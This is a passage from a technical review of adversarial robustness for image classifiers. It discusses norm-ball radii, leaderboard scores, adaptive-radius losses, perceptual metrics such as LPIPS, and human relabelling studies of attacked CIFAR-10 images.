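Later papers often justify their choice of radius by convention. *SORA* (2026), which studies fast adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets, "similar to all previous works". For greyscale images of tissue, it reduces the radius to 3/255 to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid accidentally changing the true label. So the radius depends on the kind of image, and the researchers judge when to adjust it. The convention is still precise enough that RobustBench attaches a note to seven CIFAR-10 entries because they used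 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tries to justify a limit by visual inspection. It reports that PGD's changes to CIFAR-10 images were barely detectable at 16/255, but that at 30/255 the class was "severely altered and hard to recognize". By that account, 8/255 leaves a comfortable margin. But the altered horse from Bartoldson and colleagues lies within 8/255, and people disagreed with its label. That one image refutes the claim that labels stay the same throughout every ball of that size, though it doesn't show how common the problem is.

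Researchers have set some ℓ2 radii by arithmetic. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) starts from the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 and scales it roughly with the square root of the number of values in the image. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the radius grows sevenfold, to 3.5. The paper uses 3.5 for a reduced version of ImageNet and 3 for the full one. This scaling keeps the typical change per value the same, but larger pictures also contain more detail, and people may react differently to the same change per value. The paper does not optimize the radius and leaves a more direct way of setting it to future work.

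Some conclusions hold when the radius changes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) ran its experiments at 4/255 and repeated them at 8/255. The robust classifiers' test accuracy fell slightly, but the trends stayed the same. This kind of check supports findings about how classifiers behave. It doesn't help determine which answers are wrong, because the correct label can change from one radius to the next.

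### A common scale

Fixed radii let researchers compare work done years apart. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published has 44.04% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the current leader scores almost 30 points higher on the same test. The table lists the entries with the highest robust accuracy. Bunzel took the figures in the lower two rows from RobustBench in 2026.

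| Test | Top entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside a trained network. Its two scores here come from AutoAttack alone and may be too high. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a stronger attack lowered one MeanSparse classifier's robust accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%.

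The leaderboard is also an incomplete record of progress, since its newest entries date from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) already reached 71.0% on ImageNet, almost nine points above the top entry, with a network of about a billion parameters.

Scores are comparable only within one norm. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists ImageNet classifiers under three norms, including ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes:

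| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| XCiT-S12 | 41.8% | 46.2% | 22.7% |
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-S are about a point apart under ℓ∞ and 23 points apart under ℓ2. RobArch-L leads under ℓ∞ but falls behind XCiT-S12 and ViT-S under the other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) measured a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 points across ten leading CIFAR-10 classifiers. Reporting several norms would show these differences, but the leaderboard would lose the single ranking that makes it attractive.

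Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a classifier lost by being made robust. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of matching architecture and found that their clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. Balls that are too large for the data could cause some of this loss, since an accurate classifier can't become robust over them without getting some clean images wrong. Adversarial training is also a harder optimisation problem, and Bunzel's comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

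Some researchers reject the scale more broadly, arguing that ℓp robustness is largely detached from security and real-world robustness. They cite an experiment in which adversarial training cut a classifier's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. RobustBench's organisers defend continued work on ℓp robustness by listing its other uses, such as adapting a network to a new task or making its decisions easier to interpret. Those uses are a reason to train classifiers on norm balls, but they don't make the resulting score a measure of security or of agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues compared 17 leaderboard classifiers and found that agreement with people did not rise with robust accuracy.

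### Letting the radius vary with the input

Much of the trouble comes from using one radius for every image. Chowdhury and Urner reduce the problem to two equally likely points, one of each class, closer together than the radius *r*. A classifier that labels both points correctly has a robust error of 100%. One that gives both points the same label has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible, but it misclassifies half the data.

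They also prove that a fixed radius is harmless if almost no inputs lie near the boundary of the Bayes classifier, the classifier with the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. The margin rate is the probability that an input lies within *r* of that boundary. If the margin rate is 1%, the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most one percentage point above the lowest possible robust error, and the most robust classifier's ordinary error is at most one point above the lowest possible ordinary error.

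A radius can be too small for some inputs even when it suits others. In another of Chowdhury and Urner's examples, two points on the left of a plane have heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two on the right have heights 0.9 and 2. The upper point in each pair belongs to one class and the lower point to the other. The left pair limits the common radius to 0.1. A flat boundary at height 1 passes the test, although it is only 0.1 above the lower point on the right. A boundary that rose to 1.45 on the right would leave 0.55 on either side, but it would get the same score at radius 0.1.

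Their adaptive robust loss turns the idea of a separate ball for each input into a formula. Let *B*ʰ(*x*) be the largest ball around *x* in which the classifier *h* keeps its answer constant, and let *h*\* be the Bayes classifier, extended to inputs outside the data by giving them the label of the nearest class region. Then

$$\ell^{\,ar}(h,x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\,h(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ B^{h^*}(x)\nsubseteq B^{h}(x)\,\}.$$

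A classifier fails on *x* if it mislabels *x* or if its answer changes closer to *x* than the Bayes classifier's does. The second condition can never apply to the Bayes classifier, which is being compared with itself. Its loss is therefore its ordinary error, with no penalty for changing its answer where the class changes.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, reached a similar proposal independently. Their ideal is the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, which also extends the Bayes classifier by nearest region, but they replace the ball with a region of another shape:

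$$V_x=\{x' : d(x',x) < d(x',\text{ nearest input of the other class})\}.$$

Every point in *V*x is closer to *x* than to anything in the other class, so its nearest class region is that of *x*, and the ideal classifier returns the same label throughout *V*x. Requiring a constant label on each of these regions therefore does not reduce accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input, though one may be robust on larger regions around some inputs.

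The number line from the previous section shows how the proposals differ. Inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the true class of each input is its sign. The table gives the share of inputs on which each classifier fails.

| Classifier | Fixed radius of 0.1 | Adaptive robust loss | Regions *V*x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary at 0.02 | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

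Neither proposal penalizes the perfect classifier, but the adaptive loss heavily penalizes the one with the misplaced boundary. For the input 0.5, the Bayes classifier's ball has a radius of 0.5 and the other classifier's has a radius of 0.48, which counts as a failure. The same happens at every positive input, so a classifier with a slightly misplaced boundary scores as badly as one that ignores the input. The regions *V*x produce fewer failures because, on this line, they extend only halfway from *x* to the boundary. For the input 0.04, the region contains every number above 0.02, so only inputs between 0 and 0.04 fail.

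### Why the adaptive loss cannot be computed from data

An ordinary loss needs only the classifier's output and a labelled example. The adaptive robust loss also needs *B*ʰ\*(*x*), which depends on the Bayes classifier, and anyone who had that classifier would not need to train another. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that, because of this dependence, their definition is not technically a loss function.

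Their substitute, a ball that reaches at most halfway to the nearest example with a different label, can be too large when data are sparse. Suppose the sample contains the positive number 0.04 and the nearest negative example is −0.30. Half the distance between them is 0.17, so the ball runs from −0.13 to 0.21. It crosses the true boundary at 0, and the perfect classifier fails again. More data would shrink the ball, but high-dimensional inputs could require an enormous amount. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a simple nearest-neighbour classifier trained with such balls becomes accurate given enough examples. The sample size in their guarantee includes the factor 3ᵈ, where *d* is the number of values in an input. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor alone has more than 1,400 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

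Checking every point in each ball is also difficult, so one proposal is to test randomly chosen points instead. This takes little computation, but it gives up the worst-case search that distinguishes an adversarial test from a test with random noise.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which learning methods approach their ideal classifier as data accumulate, without estimating a radius for each example. They prove that labelling each input by a vote of its *k* nearest examples works if *k* grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. With a smaller *k*, the method can reach the best possible accuracy and still fail to become robust, because robustness requires it to be right at every point of a region rather than at most of them. These results describe the limit of unlimited data, so they don't provide a score for a particular network trained on a particular dataset.

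A variable radius also loses some of the fixed ball's practical advantages. Adding labelled images can change the radii, so two laboratories with different samples could score the same classifier differently. Both proposals still measure distance with a chosen metric and use labelled data to locate the boundary between classes, so they share the weakness of the other separation arguments.

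## How well norms and perceptual metrics match what people see

Varying the radius doesn't help if the distance ranks images differently than people do. To compare distances with human vision, researchers have tested whether people notice a change to an image and, in other experiments, what label they give the altered image.

### Noticing a change and changing the label

As an alteration grows, people usually notice it well before they would change the label. The original label may therefore still be right for every image in a norm ball, even if people can see some of the changes. Only an experiment in which people relabel the altered images can show that the robustness score marks answers as failures when people would consider them correct.

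Researchers test whether people notice a change by showing the same person the original and the altered image. To test whether the change affects how people label the image, they should show each person only one version, because someone who has seen the original horse already knows what the altered copy is supposed to show.

### The two errors of a norm ball

A norm ball can exclude changes that people cannot see and include visible ones. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, give an example of each for an ℓ∞ radius of 8 steps out of 255. In a photograph of a cat, they changed a box of 8 by 12 pixels at the centre. People did not notice until the change reached 35 steps, but Inception V3, a standard ImageNet network, labelled the picture "lynx" at 20. Changes of 20 to 34 steps therefore fool the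 network without being seen, and a defender who considers only the ball will miss them. They also changed a photograph of a panda in the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. People noticed that change at 4 steps, well inside the ball.

No single radius corrects both errors. A radius of 35 would cover the small box on the cat, but people noticed a larger box on the same photograph at a distance of only 12.

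The same two errors occur with labels. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes CIFAR-10 pictures of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. People still see a dog and a horse, but a network labels them "cat" and "truck". The ℓ2 distance from the originals is at least 15.83, more than thirty times the usual radius of 0.5, so the ball excludes a harmless-looking change that makes the network misclassify the pictures. Sharif and colleagues also ran a relabelling experiment to test whether a ball includes changes that alter the label.

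### How far people can be pushed before they notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how much an image must change before people notice, without assuming any norm-ball radius. They altered three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) in ten ways each. Eight alterations were simple patterns, such as changing one colour value, scattered dots, the animal's eyes or the whole picture. The other two were FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception V3. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the alteration one step at a time and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

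People stopped at different distances for different patterns, which they should not do if the distance matches human perception. For the macaw, the median ℓ2 distance, in steps of 1/255, was 1,049 along the PGD direction and 4,402 when the whole picture changed.

One comparison shows that no p-norm matches what people see. Two of the patterns each changed 288 red values by the same number of steps, *a*. The size of such a change is *a* × 288^(1/*p*) for any *p* above zero, so if a p-norm matched perception, people would stop at the same *a* for both patterns. On the cat photograph, the median was 62 steps when the changed values were scattered and 37 when they were around the eyes. The medians differ because people look at eyes, while a p-norm does not depend on where the changes are.

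The 2020 paper summarises the mismatch as a ratio. For each photograph, it divides the largest median distance at which people noticed a change by the smallest such distance, so a perfect measure would score 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| 3-norm | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
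| Inception V3 features (ℓ2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

In the 2019 analysis, the 3-norm was the best overall fit, though still a poor one. Earth mover's distance and the structural similarity index (SSIM) did far worse. Earth mover's distance here is the least total shift needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

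The extreme ratios depend partly on the patterns that changed a single colour value. About half the participants never noticed those changes, even at the maximum of 128 steps, and the table leaves their answers out. The test of network features was also unusually harsh, because two of the ten alterations were attacks on the network that supplied the features. For the macaw, the median feature distance was 13.6 along the PGD direction and 1.8 for scattered red dots. Three photographs are too few to estimate how large the mismatch is for images in general, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that equal distance means equal visibility.

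### When people change the label

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three relabelling studies, one for each common norm. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three sets. The first set was unaltered. The researchers altered the second to fool a robust network published by Mądry and colleagues while trying to keep the images recognisable. They altered the third to fool people as well. The second and third sets were about equally far from the originals, so comparing them isolates the effect of the direction of the change. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

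| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the MNIST digits by hand, and people were about as confident in the new labels they gave the edited digits as others were in their labels for the originals. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used an automatic attack that also lowered the SSIM between the altered image and the original. People were much less sure of those images. In the ℓ∞ study, their confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. Participants had to choose one of the ten classes and could not answer "can't tell", so some of the lost accuracy must come from guesses about ambiguous images rather than from people clearly seeing another animal.

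The CIFAR-10 changes were also larger than the usual limits. Their ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and their ℓ2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Their experiment shows that people may keep or abandon a label at the same distance, depending on the direction of the change, but not how often this happens within the norm balls that leaderboards use.

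### When another class is closer than a noisy copy

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (Ma and Ying, 2020) uses an optical illusion to show that ℓ2 distance can fail to match what people see. The original picture looks like a face. A local change turns it into a picture of two fish, at an ℓ2 distance of 43.02 from the original. Adding noise to the original instead leaves the face intact, but the ℓ2 distance is 89.17. Any ℓ2 ball around the original that contains the noisy face therefore also contains the fish.

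Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) finds the same reversal in MNIST, where an image can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm does better there because turning one digit into another usually means switching some pixels almost completely from black to white, while noise can change every pixel only slightly. But ℓ∞ distance can also fail to match perception. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack of ℓ∞ size 16/255 that can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print, whereas random noise of the same size means nothing to a viewer.

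Tramèr and colleagues turn the common fault in these examples into a definition. As before, *c*(*x*) is the oracle's label. A distance *d* between images is aligned with the oracle if, for all images *x*, *x*₁ and *x*₂,

$$c(x)=c(x_1)\ \text{ and }\ c(x_2)\neq c(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2).$$

A distance is aligned with the oracle only if every image of the same class as *x* is closer to *x* than any image outside the class. A single exception makes the distance misaligned, and the face, its noisy copy and the fish are an exception for ℓ2. If the distance is misaligned, a classifier trained at any radius can be too sensitive to some changes or too invariant to others.

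### Why an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

An aligned distance would remedy this, but building one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 4 by showing how to make either from the other.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance *d* for the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

1. Choose one correctly labelled example of each class, *a*₁ to *a*₁₀.
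2. Take any new image *x* that the oracle can label, and call its unknown class *y*.
3. The example *a*y belongs to the same class as *x*, and the other nine examples do not. By the definition of alignment, *d*(*x*, *a*y) is smaller than each of the other nine distances.
4. So the nearest example is always *a*y. A classifier that returns the label of the nearest example returns *y*, which is correct.

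This nearest-neighbour classifier needs only ten labelled images and no training, and it correctly classifies every image that the oracle can label, including attacked ones.

For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect classifier *f* and defines the distance between two images as 0 if *f* gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Images of the same class are then at distance 0 and images of different classes are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

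### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma implies that a simple formula for distance can respect every human label only if the same formula would also solve image classification. It does not rule out such a distance, and it does not cover distances that are right most of the time.

An approximately aligned distance gives an approximately correct classifier. Suppose we draw *x* and the ten examples at random, and each comparison in step 3 fails with a probability of at most 0.1%. The nearest-neighbour classifier makes nine comparisons, so it errs on at most 0.9% of images. But good classifiers already exist, and a network with 95% clean accuracy yields a 0-or-1 distance that puts most unaltered images in the right order. The network's mistakes are concentrated on attacked images, which are the ones a robustness test needs the distance for. A low average error on random images is therefore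 little evidence of how well a distance works against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

A misaligned distance can also define a safe ball if the radius is small enough, though the ball leaves out many images with the original label. The lemma rules out only an easy way to include all images with that label and no others.

The lemma also does not apply to whether people notice a change. A photograph of a horse may look much more like a copy altered until it resembles a deer than like a photograph of a different horse. A perfect measure of visible difference would place the altered copy closer, so it would by definition be misaligned with the labels. It would still be useful, because it would identify changes too faint to justify a new label. Most work on perceptual metrics has this more modest goal.

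### Distances computed from a network's features

The best-known learned metric is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced for comparing images in general. It passes both images through a network and compares the network's internal values, called activations, at several layers. Each layer has a list of activations for each position in the image. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, and combines the squared differences:

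$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\left\| w_l\odot\big(a_{l,p}(x)-a_{l,p}(x_0)\big)\right\|_2^2$$

Here *a*l,p is the scaled list at layer *l* and position *p*, *N*l is the number of positions, and the weights *w*l multiply the list entry by entry. If one position has activations (3, 4) in the first image and (4, 3) in the second, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, that position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

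Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. People scored only 73.9% by the paper's measure because they sometimes disagree. The ℓ2 norm scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Distances based on AlexNet, an older image network, scored 68.9% without any tuning on the human judgements, which closes about half the gap between ℓ2 and people. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep people's attention on low-level appearance rather than on what the picture showed. The paper's metric, LPIPS, therefore began as a measure of visible similarity and was not meant to track labels.

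In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) replaced the norm ball with an LPIPS ball. Their threat model lets an attacker use any image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. They kept Mądry and colleagues' min-max training formula and changed only the constraint on the attacker. Because an LPIPS ball has a complicated shape, the training attack cannot simply trim each pixel back to a limit as PGD does. Instead, it tries to raise the classifier's loss after subtracting a penalty for any LPIPS distance beyond the limit.

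Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting classifiers with five kinds of attack that they had not used in training: ℓ2, ℓ∞, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, their best classifier withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm and 0.5% in the ℓ∞ norm. However, it was less accurate under the ℓ∞ attack alone, at 45.0% compared with 55.7% for the network trained against that attack. Their strongest LPIPS attack still reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

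In a test of the perceptual metric LPIPS, people saw an original and an altered image for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across the different attacks and strengths, the share of people who saw a difference correlated with LPIPS at 0.94. This supports using LPIPS to set attacks of different types to a similar visibility. Because the correlation is between averages for groups of images, it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict which individual alterations people will notice.

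### Newer metrics and attacks on them

For individual images, the evidence is much weaker. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for collecting human ratings of unrestricted attacks, which recolour or otherwise alter an image without a norm limit. It compared the ratings with scores from 15 metrics that measure an altered image against its original. The best-matching metric, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three of the attacks the correlation was close to zero.

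Pixel norms have also matched human perception poorly in recent tests. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten people 40 images altered by four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ radius of 16 steps, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. The attacks were clearly not equally visible despite their equal radii, but the percentages only rank them against each other because everyone had to pick half the images.

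At smaller radii, whether people notice a change depends on the picture and the test. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers compared face photographs with altered copies, and at 4/255 they identified the altered one no better than chance. Participants in Sen and colleagues' study, who could switch back and forth between versions of the panda, noticed an FGSM change of the same size.

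Some researchers now use learned metrics more cautiously. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It treats the low value at 8/255 as evidence of less measured distortion but does not call the changes imperceptible.

A learned metric is itself a neural network, so attackers can fool it too. They can look for a faint change that greatly alters the network's activations, as the PGD attack on the macaw did. They can also look for a change that people see plainly but that barely affects the activations, in which case a threat model based on the metric would admit an image it was meant to exclude. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that LPIPS and the newer metric DreamSim are vulnerable to adversarial changes.

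The same paper describes three ways to make a metric more robust to attack. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. LipSim trains a replacement for DreamSim whose features can change no more than the image does, which allows certified limits on how much an attack can distort the metric. The paper's own method builds the metric from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, using recent techniques for making CLIP robust as a classifier. These methods make a metric harder to manipulate, but they don't ensure that it matches human judgments. LipSim's guarantee also relies on a pixel norm to measure changes to the image, which is the kind of norm that perceptual metrics were supposed to replace.

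## Attacked CIFAR-10 images that people also misread

Sharif and colleagues got people to stop choosing the original label, but only with changes three to twelve times larger than leaderboards allow. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 and estimated how common it is. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only just above 70% when clean accuracy was close to 100%, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

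### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images that resembled CIFAR-10. The images came from generative models and varied in quality, which the team measured by FID, a score that reaches 0 when artificial images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the networks' losses under attack. For training images of perfect quality, the formula is

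$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The two fractions shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. To convert losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A network with 316 million parameters, trained on 100 million perfect images, would have a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 74.5%. With a thousand times as many parameters and images, its accuracy would rise to about 87%. With no limit on either, the loss would fall to 0.48 and the accuracy would stop at 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 89.8% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, still cites both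 the accuracy ceiling and the estimate of the computation needed to approach it.

The ceiling is an extrapolation from networks that scored at least 15 points below it. The straight line relating loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere, because it gives accuracies above 100% once the loss drops below 0.34. The team also fitted a second formula, which accounts better for poor training images. Its loss levels off at 0.52, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86.8% on the same line. These accuracies are measured with a 40-step PGD attack, which gives results about a point higher than AutoAttack. The fits therefore support a ceiling well below 100%, but they don't establish that it is exactly 90%.

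### What three people and GPT-4 saw

If the loss never falls to zero, the formula may be wrong, or some attacked images may be impossible to label correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the errors of their best classifier. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%, so it mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. It mislabelled about 632 of these even without an attack, since its clean accuracy is 93.68%.

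Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images. For each one, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high before seeing the unaltered copy and labelling it the same way. The team also gave the attacked images and similar instructions to GPT-4, an AI model that can describe pictures.

GPT-4 gave the original label for 1,160 images, or 44%. The three people averaged about 1,675, or 64%. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered copies, and each person's fell by at least 21%.

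Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so the team counted an image as valid, meaning it still showed its original class, only if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

The rule is fairly generous to the original label. If two people confidently see a deer and the third confidently sees a horse, an image originally labelled as a horse is still valid. Guessing can also make an image valid. If all four labellers picked among the ten classes at random, at least two would choose the original label about 5% of the time.

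Bartoldson and colleagues classed 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, as deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong label as the classifier. An image in which everyone sees a deer and the classifier returns "frog" is therefore not counted as deceptive. In the deceptive images, the attack had added what looked like parts of birds, deer or dogs that were not in the original photographs. The other 443 or so invalid images were ambiguous.

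To estimate a human score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier got right. Adding the 1,675 gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46% before rounding. This is very close to the ceiling from the scaling law, and they take the agreement as support for both figures.

### Rescoring the classifier

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which leaves 9,273. Another option is to give the classifier credit for the deceptive images and drop only the ambiguous ones.

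| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Right | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| All dropped | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Deceptive count as right, ambiguous dropped | 7,655 | 9,557 | about 80.1% |
| Deceptive count as right, ambiguous as failures | 7,655 | 10,000 | about 76.6% |

Bartoldson and colleagues published the scores in the upper two rows. The lower two are estimates based on their figure of 39%. The score of 80.1% is probably a little too high, because it excludes any image that people clearly saw as one new class and the classifier labelled as another. The classifier's answers on those images are wrong by either standard.

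Most of the classifier's failures remain under any of these rules. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 (72%) are valid, and at least one labeller could still recognise the original class in each of those. The norm ball therefore accounts for about six of the 26 points between this classifier and a perfect score.

Removing the invalid images doesn't bring the classifier's score much closer to the human score either. The estimated human score also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human score was bound to rise, since most of the removed images were ones the same three people had misread. Those three people still mislabelled about 17% of the valid images on average.

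### How much the human estimate can support

Three people are too few to show how much human answers vary, and these three knew what the experiment was about. The web page they used was headed "Guess the perturbed image!" and displayed their running accuracy and their agreement with the network. They may have learned to look past the alterations, or to expect tricks where there were none. They also had to choose one of the ten classes, so they could indicate "can't tell" only through the confidence rating. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of labellers and put some of the images in a public online quiz so others could add their answers.

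The largest assumption is that people would give the original label to the 7,371 images that nobody looked at. If people would label 5% of them differently, the estimated human score would fall from 90.46% to 86.8%. Each disagreement would be an invariance failure, because the classifier kept the original label on all of these images, and counting these failures as errors would lower the cleaned score from 79.49% to about 75.5%. The study did not measure the true share. It could be close to zero, since an attack designed to change the classifier's answer isn't particularly likely to change what people see while leaving that answer the same.

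The set of invalid images also depends on which classifier the team attacked, and attacks on robust networks tend to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. Other researchers therefore can't simply reuse the remaining 9,273 images as a cleaned benchmark. GPT-4's 1,160 correct answers are also little evidence of its own robustness, because nobody designed the images to fool it.

The two figures near 90% may agree by coincidence. The human figure is the classifier's score plus the share of images that the classifier got wrong but people recognised, so it changes with the classifier. If a classifier had 60% robust accuracy and people recognised 64% of its failures, the human figure would be about 85%. They would have to recognise 76% for it to reach 90% again. The ceiling from the scaling law applies to a hypothetical network of unlimited size that faces attacks designed for it. Bartoldson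 and colleagues note that their human figures do not show how people would perform if the attacks targeted them.

A ceiling on human agreement would not necessarily be a ceiling on robust accuracy, because a classifier that ignored the changes in the deceptive images would keep the original labels and score higher. The invalid images do limit any classifier that agrees with people, but by less than the 90% figure suggests. A classifier that matched the majority on all 284 deceptive images would be marked wrong on each of them, so its robust accuracy could be at most about 97.2%. The ambiguous images don't lower this limit, since people give no clear answer on them. A deliberate search for label-changing perturbations around the other test images might lower it further.

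### Later evidence from people

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication with more labellers. The closest independent support is Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort used images from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and attacked a different kind of classifier, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several copies of the image at different resolutions.

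Fort showed a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255, one of a house and one of the sea, and gave them a short list of classes. Most took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. This shows that such images aren't limited to one classifier or dataset. But Fort selected the two images, and a short list that includes the classifier's wrong answer makes agreement with it more likely, so the demonstration doesn't show how common such images are.

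The same paper shows why researchers should check the size of an alteration before they attribute people's misreadings to the norm ball. An earlier attack on Fort's classifier was meant to stay within 8/255. Because of a programming error, each round started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the changes could build up to 160/255 over 20 rounds.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger study, in which 330 people recruited online each saw 50 images, some unaltered and some attacked at radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Participants said whether an image had been altered, not what it showed. *SCOOTER* doesn't provide a cleaned version of the CIFAR-10 test either, because it deals with unrestricted attacks.

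### Do overlapping classes explain the ceiling?

Other researchers explain the limit on robust accuracy by uncertainty in the data. A photograph that looks like a cat may in fact show a dog from behind. If 60% of the photographs that look exactly like this are cats, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

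$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\max_k p(k|x)\right]$$

where *p*(*k*|*x*) is the probability that input *x* belongs to class *k*.

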